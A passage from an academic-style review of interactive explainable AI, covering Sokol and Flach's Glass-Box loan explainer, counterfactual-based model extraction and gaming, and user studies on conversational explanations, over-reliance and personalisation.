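Each Glass-Box counterfactual contains at least one exact threshold from the tree. In the invented loan example, the applicant asks "Why?" twice and learns the tree's only three thresholds, which are £500 in savings, 24 months and age 25. If she guessed there were no others, she could learn how the tree treats everybody by asking eight "What if?" questions, one for each combination.

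A competitor could use such answers to copy a model that the bank wants to keep secret. Sokol and Flach warned in their 2019 workshop paper that long counterfactuals reveal the most. One of their examples, from a different credit data set, states four conditions at once. With some kinds of model, a counterfactual can also expose real people's records from the training data. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) prove that counterfactuals are enough to reconstruct tree-based models perfectly.

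Applicants could also game the model. Someone who learns that she is more likely to be approved with no savings account than with a small one might close her account before applying. This harms the bank because closing the account doesn't make her more likely to repay. The bank would probably be pleased if she instead responded to an explanation by paying off another loan.

Sokol and Flach suggest three defences, and each takes away something that made the explanations useful.

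| Defence | How it works | Cost to an honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit | Untrusted users get only a certain number of explanations | She may run out before she finds a change she can make |
| Noise | The system shifts each threshold by a random amount | She may save the stated sum and still get a refusal |
| Vague wording | "Slightly older" replaces "older than 25" | She can't tell how long to wait or how much to save |

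Sokol and Flach cite earlier evidence that people like vague wording, but whether people like an explanation is a weak test of it when an applicant needs a specific number to act on. They expect post-hoc explanations to reveal less about the model, because these don't come directly from it. A bank that wants to protect its model therefore has a reason to choose post-hoc explanations, even though they are more likely to be wrong. Publishing the model would end the bank's worry about theft, but not about applicants gaming it.

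### The cost of building it

The conversation was the hardest part of Glass-Box to build, even with ready-made components. Sokol and Flach started with Amazon's Alexa but had to switch because it required them to process the data on an online server. In hindsight, they would have let users enter their details on a web form instead of by voice or printed card. Each new data set also needs its own notes and possibly a newly trained language module.

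They concluded that the effort is seldom worthwhile unless someone intends to deploy the system. For research, they recommend a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automated system. This person interprets the user's questions, runs the explanation software and passes on the results, but may take only actions the researchers defined in advance. This saves labour and prevents a clunky voice from spoiling people's opinion of the explanations.

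Language models have since come to do much of what the hidden person did. In the 2026 chatbot, a language model works out what the user wants to know and picks one of a fixed set of explanation tools. Ordinary code then runs that tool on the credit model, and the language model puts the result into plain words. Because the figures come from the code, the language model has less opportunity to invent them. Xuan and colleagues didn't have to train a separate module to recognise questions, but they still had to describe what each explanation is for, how it works and what people shouldn't conclude from it. A designer has to adapt these descriptions to each new model and data set.

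## Do people understand more when they can ask questions?

Sokol and Flach recommended Wizard of Oz studies for research on conversational XAI (explainable AI delivered through dialogue). Zhang, Yang and Li ran one with 120 people in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023). Each participant saw five photographs that three neural networks had labelled identically, along with explanations that marked the parts of the picture each network had relied on. Participants had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new photographs, and because the labels were identical, they could base their choice only on the explanations.

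Some participants saw explanations from LIME, which scores segments of the picture. The others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which uses signals from inside the network to draw a heat map over the picture. After everyone had taken the test once, half of the participants typed questions to what they thought was an AI system but was a human expert. The other half reread the explanations for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Then everyone took the test again.

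| Explanation | Group | Share correct before | Share correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| LIME | Reading | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Guessing would have scored 0.33, so people learned almost nothing from LIME's explanations until they could ask questions about them. Even afterwards, they got nearly half the answers wrong. The explanations stayed the same throughout, although some participants asked for different ones.

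Zhang and colleagues chose photographs for which the better networks also had the more sensible-looking explanations. In one example, the best network recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body, while a worse one also relied on the background. A participant could therefore do well by learning what a sensible explanation looks like and picking the network that had one. If the photographs had been chosen at random, a participant who did this might have picked the wrong network.

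The experts could also tell people things that weren't on the page. Many of the 397 questions people asked them were about basic machine learning concepts or how the explanation method worked, and a short written introduction might have answered those just as well.

### Conversation against written answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) made roughly that comparison with 42 people in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* Participants predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the same plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a language model about the plots, and the other could look up written questions and answers.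 Neither group could change the plots.

The researchers then took the help away and tested what people had learned. The conversation group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for the group with written answers. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34% and 31%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but the study had no group without help, so it can't show whether either kind contributed.

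Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary and report that people made only modest use of the assistance. They also say that a much larger sample would probably not change the result much, because the observed difference was so small. That seems too confident, because an estimate from 42 people in two groups is imprecise, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

A larger experiment did find a benefit. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues gave two groups the same kinds of explanation of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group received all the explanations at once in a written report. The other group clicked on questions in a chat window, such as which attributes mattered most or what would have to be different to change the prediction, and saw only the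 answers to the questions they chose.

Before seeing any explanations, participants judged the incomes of ten people, and the two groups did about equally well. At the end, they said what the model would predict for the same ten people. The group that had asked questions did significantly better (p = 0.004). But its members didn't feel that they understood more and were no more confident in their answers, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect.

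The study's exclusions weaken this result. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They removed those who had rushed, failed attention checks or not finished, as well as those who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a feature the researchers had filled with random values. People who had learned little from the explanations were probably more likely to make that mistake, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people the experiment was meant to measure.

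Participants in the chat group chose which explanations to see, but they couldn't exclude a feature from a counterfactual. It isn't clear that even this choice mattered, because the chat also delivered the material in small pieces, and showing the same pieces in a fixed order might have worked as well.

The people who understood the model best asked especially often what would happen if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Across the chat group, people who asked more about specific features tended to understand the model better (a correlation of 0.51). This doesn't show that the questions improved their understanding, since more attentive people may have asked more of them. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the what-if question as the least useful. If it did help them, people are not very good judges of which explanations they need, which is a problem for a system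 that relies on them to choose.

Trials like these are still rare. In *Beyond one-shot explanations* (2025), Mindlin, Beer and colleagues screened 1,339 publications on dialogue-based explanation and kept 15. They found important limitations in how researchers evaluate such systems.

### Over-reliance

Understanding a model is useful partly because it helps people notice the model's mistakes. But one of the larger experiments suggests that explanations can make people more likely to follow a model's advice when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance.

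In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided on each application alone, then saw the advice of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and a third got the same five from a chatbot with buttons. A fourth used a similar chatbot that also compared the explanations with the reasons the participant had given. The last group typed questions to an agent built on GPT-4, which chose among the five kinds of explanation and put the results into words.

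| Group | Accuracy | Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | Took correct advice after a wrong answer | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 52 |
| Chatbot that discussed the user's reasons | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 62 |

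Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people more willing to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. When people using the agent started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer only about one time in nine.

Most of the fall had already happened with the dashboard, so conversation was not the main cause. The two chatbots with buttons were not significantly worse than the dashboard on this measure, but the agent was. He and colleagues suspect that explanations give people an exaggerated sense of how well they understand the model, and that fluent text strengthens that impression. In line with this, people who reported understanding the system better also tended to over-rely on it more. The measure is rather coarse, since each participant saw only about three pieces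 of wrong advice. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a newer one might explain the advice better but might also be more persuasive.

He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation can give people a better understanding than the dashboard, but their own test did not support that hypothesis. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the system. On the objective measure of understanding, the agent group did significantly worse than all the other groups that had explanations.

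That objective measure is also questionable because it compares the three features that a participant called most important to their own decision with the features that mattered most to the model. A loan officer who knows that the model puts great weight on income, but disagrees with that weighting, would get a low score despite understanding the model.

In all four groups with explanations, participants could edit an applicant's details and see the new prediction. But they couldn't customise the counterfactual, for example by asking for one that left income out. Participants also played the loan officer, who can follow or reject advice. People who use Glass-Box play the applicant, and a fluent explanation may persuade her to accept a refusal she should have challenged.

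The design of the conversation probably matters more than whether there is one. The 2026 trial by Xuan and colleagues found a clear benefit with a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question. The agent built by He and colleagues did not do this.

### Do people gain from changing the explanation?

None of these experiments tests Sokol and Flach's main proposal, that people should be able to change what an explanation contains. A few studies have let people do this, but they mostly measured what people liked.

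Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, come closest to the case of our loan applicant. They treat advice to a rejected applicant as a search for the cheapest set of changes that would reverse the decision:

$$I^*=\underset{I}{\arg\min}\; c(I,x,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(I(x))\neq h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's details, $I$ is a set of changes to them, $h$ is the model's decision, and $c$ is the cost of the changes to someone with preferences $w$. An applicant who tells Glass-Box to leave out her income in effect sets the cost of changing her income to infinity. But a bank doesn't know $w$, and people find it hard to state their preferences as numbers.

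The researchers built two interfaces that let people express these preferences. In the guided one, the program proposes a plan, and the user rates how hard each change would be. She can also set an acceptable range for each change. The program uses the ratings to estimate $w$ and proposes a better plan. In the exploratory interface, the user can set limits on any feature she could change and gets one or more plans within those limits, but the program doesn't learn from her choices.

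Twelve people tried both interfaces while playing fictional applicants. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Several liked the freedom of the exploratory version, but one said that it "took too much time and confused me", and none of them made elaborate use of that freedom. Since both interfaces let people shape the advice, the study cannot show whether doing so is better than receiving fixed advice. It also didn't test what anyone understood. (One of the correlations that Esfahani and colleagues report is 2.6, which is impossible, so their figures on time spent need some caution.)

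Esfahani and colleagues based the exploratory interface on an earlier tool called GAM Coach. They report that people who tested that tool liked having control over the plans, but that its counterintuitive suggestions sometimes confused them.

In another study, *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022), participants set limits on how far each feature could change and then ranked the resulting counterfactuals against others. The rankings also measure preference, and an applicant may well prefer a counterfactual that respects her limits without understanding the model any better.

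Preferences do matter when applicants need an explanation they can act on, and some evidence suggests that people often don't want the counterfactual closest to the original case. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot in which 20 participants preferred the closest counterfactual only 63.81% of the time. This counts against using distance alone to decide what to show first, as Glass-Box does until the user asks for something else. But the paper also gives some support to the alternative that Sokol and Flach rejected. After a two-day study with 41 people in credit scenarios, the researchers built a model of how people choose, and it predicted their preferred counterfactuals with 84.37% accuracy. A bank with a model like that could start with a counterfactual the applicant is likely to prefer and let the applicant correct it.

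People report that changing an explanation can help them explore. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), people used explanations of a model that recognises birds. Twenty participants found interactive counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level, and six liked editing the picture until the predicted species changed. Participants also found some of the controls confusing or inconvenient, and the researchers recommend starting with a good static explanation and making interaction optional.

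Counterfactuals may especially need that kind of care. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw how much each feature contributed. Participants couldn't adjust the counterfactuals, so the study didn't test whether doing so would help.

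The evidence is better for what-if questions, the borderline case. Mindlin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people understood a model better with an interface that let them ask such questions. They object that Cheng and colleagues did not measure what participants could guess beforehand.

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether people who can rule features in or out of a counterfactual understand more than people who get fixed ones. The gap remained in October 2026, when *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) presented a credit tool in which users build a counterfactual themselves by changing features until the prediction flips. According to the paper, a user study is still needed, and exploring by hand takes more work as the number of features grows.

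### Personalising by personality

Instead of taking questions, a designer could adapt explanations to the kind of person reading them. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI: The Rabbit Hole of Personalization?* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues doubt that this is worth much. They had 149 people check a program that flags toxic comments and highlights the words behind each decision. They then tested how well each person understood the program and compared the scores with age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits.

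Only age and openness to new ideas were linked to understanding, and older or more open people scored lower. The effects were modest. Someone 30 years older scored about two points lower out of 15, and age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variation. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that the openness result reflects a weakness in their short personality questionnaire. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different.

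But Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) found in a smaller study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, that adapting explanations to users' traits can work very well. They used a tutoring program that gives students hints and can explain why it chose each one. They recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of hard thinking, because earlier research suggested that such students tended to ignore the explanations but would learn from them. For one group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and the program prompted students to reconsider if they closed it within 27 seconds. The other group had to click a button to see the explanation.

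Between a test before the session and one after it, the 20 students in the first group achieved on average 70% of the improvement open to them, compared with 20% for the 16 in the second. That is a remarkably large effect for opening a window automatically, and the experiment needs repeating with more students. The explanations had the same content for both groups, so the experiment personalised only their delivery. It included only students with the two traits, so it can't show that matching the delivery to the student mattered. Opening the window might have helped everybody, although in an earlier study with the same tutor, highly conscientious students learned more without explanations.

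The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nimmo and colleagues gave everyone the same explanations and looked for people who did better or worse with them, but didn't test whether a different explanation would have helped anyone. Bahel and colleagues picked two traits that earlier work had tied to a specific problem, and changed the program to fix that problem.

Neither study refutes the case for letting people ask questions. Two applicants of the same age and personality can have different questions because one has just changed jobs and the other has two loans to pay off. If traits predict little about what people need, that is a reason to let them say what they need, as Sokol and Flach wanted. The participants in the toxic-comment study also shared a task, and most had little experience with AI, so we can't infer from their similarity whether an applicant and an engineer need the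 same explanation.

However, the tutoring study shows a weakness in relying on questions, which is that people who don't ask get no explanation. Nine of the 16 students who had to click for an explanation never did. Four saw no need for one, three hadn't noticed the button, and two didn't want the distraction.

### Which part of the explainer worked?

These trials disagree partly because they differ in almost everything, including the task, the type of explanation and who or what answered the questions. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), Sokol and Vogt argue that a study of a complete explainer often can't show which part of it succeeded or failed. They divide an explainer into the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the form in which people see that information, and the way the system communicates it. They want researchers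 to test each part alone, then the parts in combination, and finally the whole explainer with the people and task it is meant for, as software engineers test components before a whole program.

They worry most about an explanation that convinces people but misrepresents the model. They consider this harmful, but see a correct explanation that nobody understands as only wasted effort. A trial that measures only trust or satisfaction can't show whether a convincing explanation is correct.

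This makes Zhang and colleagues' choice of photographs look more reasonable. They made sure the explanations contained useful information before testing whether conversation helped people use it. But this means the result doesn't apply to explanations that are wrong, where a helpful expert might only make people more confident in a mistake.

He and colleagues gave every group with explanations the same five methods, so the differences between those groups must come from the delivery. But unlike people with the dashboard, those with the agent typed their own questions and read fluent prose. They also spent almost twice as long on the study. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to follow bad advice.

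Sokol and Vogt go too far when they suggest that a new method for generating counterfactuals needs only technical checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. Studies that Sokol worked on before and after his paper with Vogt show that people often draw the wrong conclusion from a correct counterfactual.

Their approach suggests how to test the 2020 proposal. Two groups of people could use the same chatbot to question the same decision tree about a refused loan. One group could rule features in or out, while the other would get the next counterfactual on a fixed list each time they asked. Both groups should see the same number of counterfactuals, since a second answer may help regardless of its content. The researchers would then ask everyone to predict the model's decisions for new applicants and to spot decisions that look wrong. Ideally,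 the participants would really want a loan, because someone playing a fictional applicant has little reason to care which features the answer leaves out.
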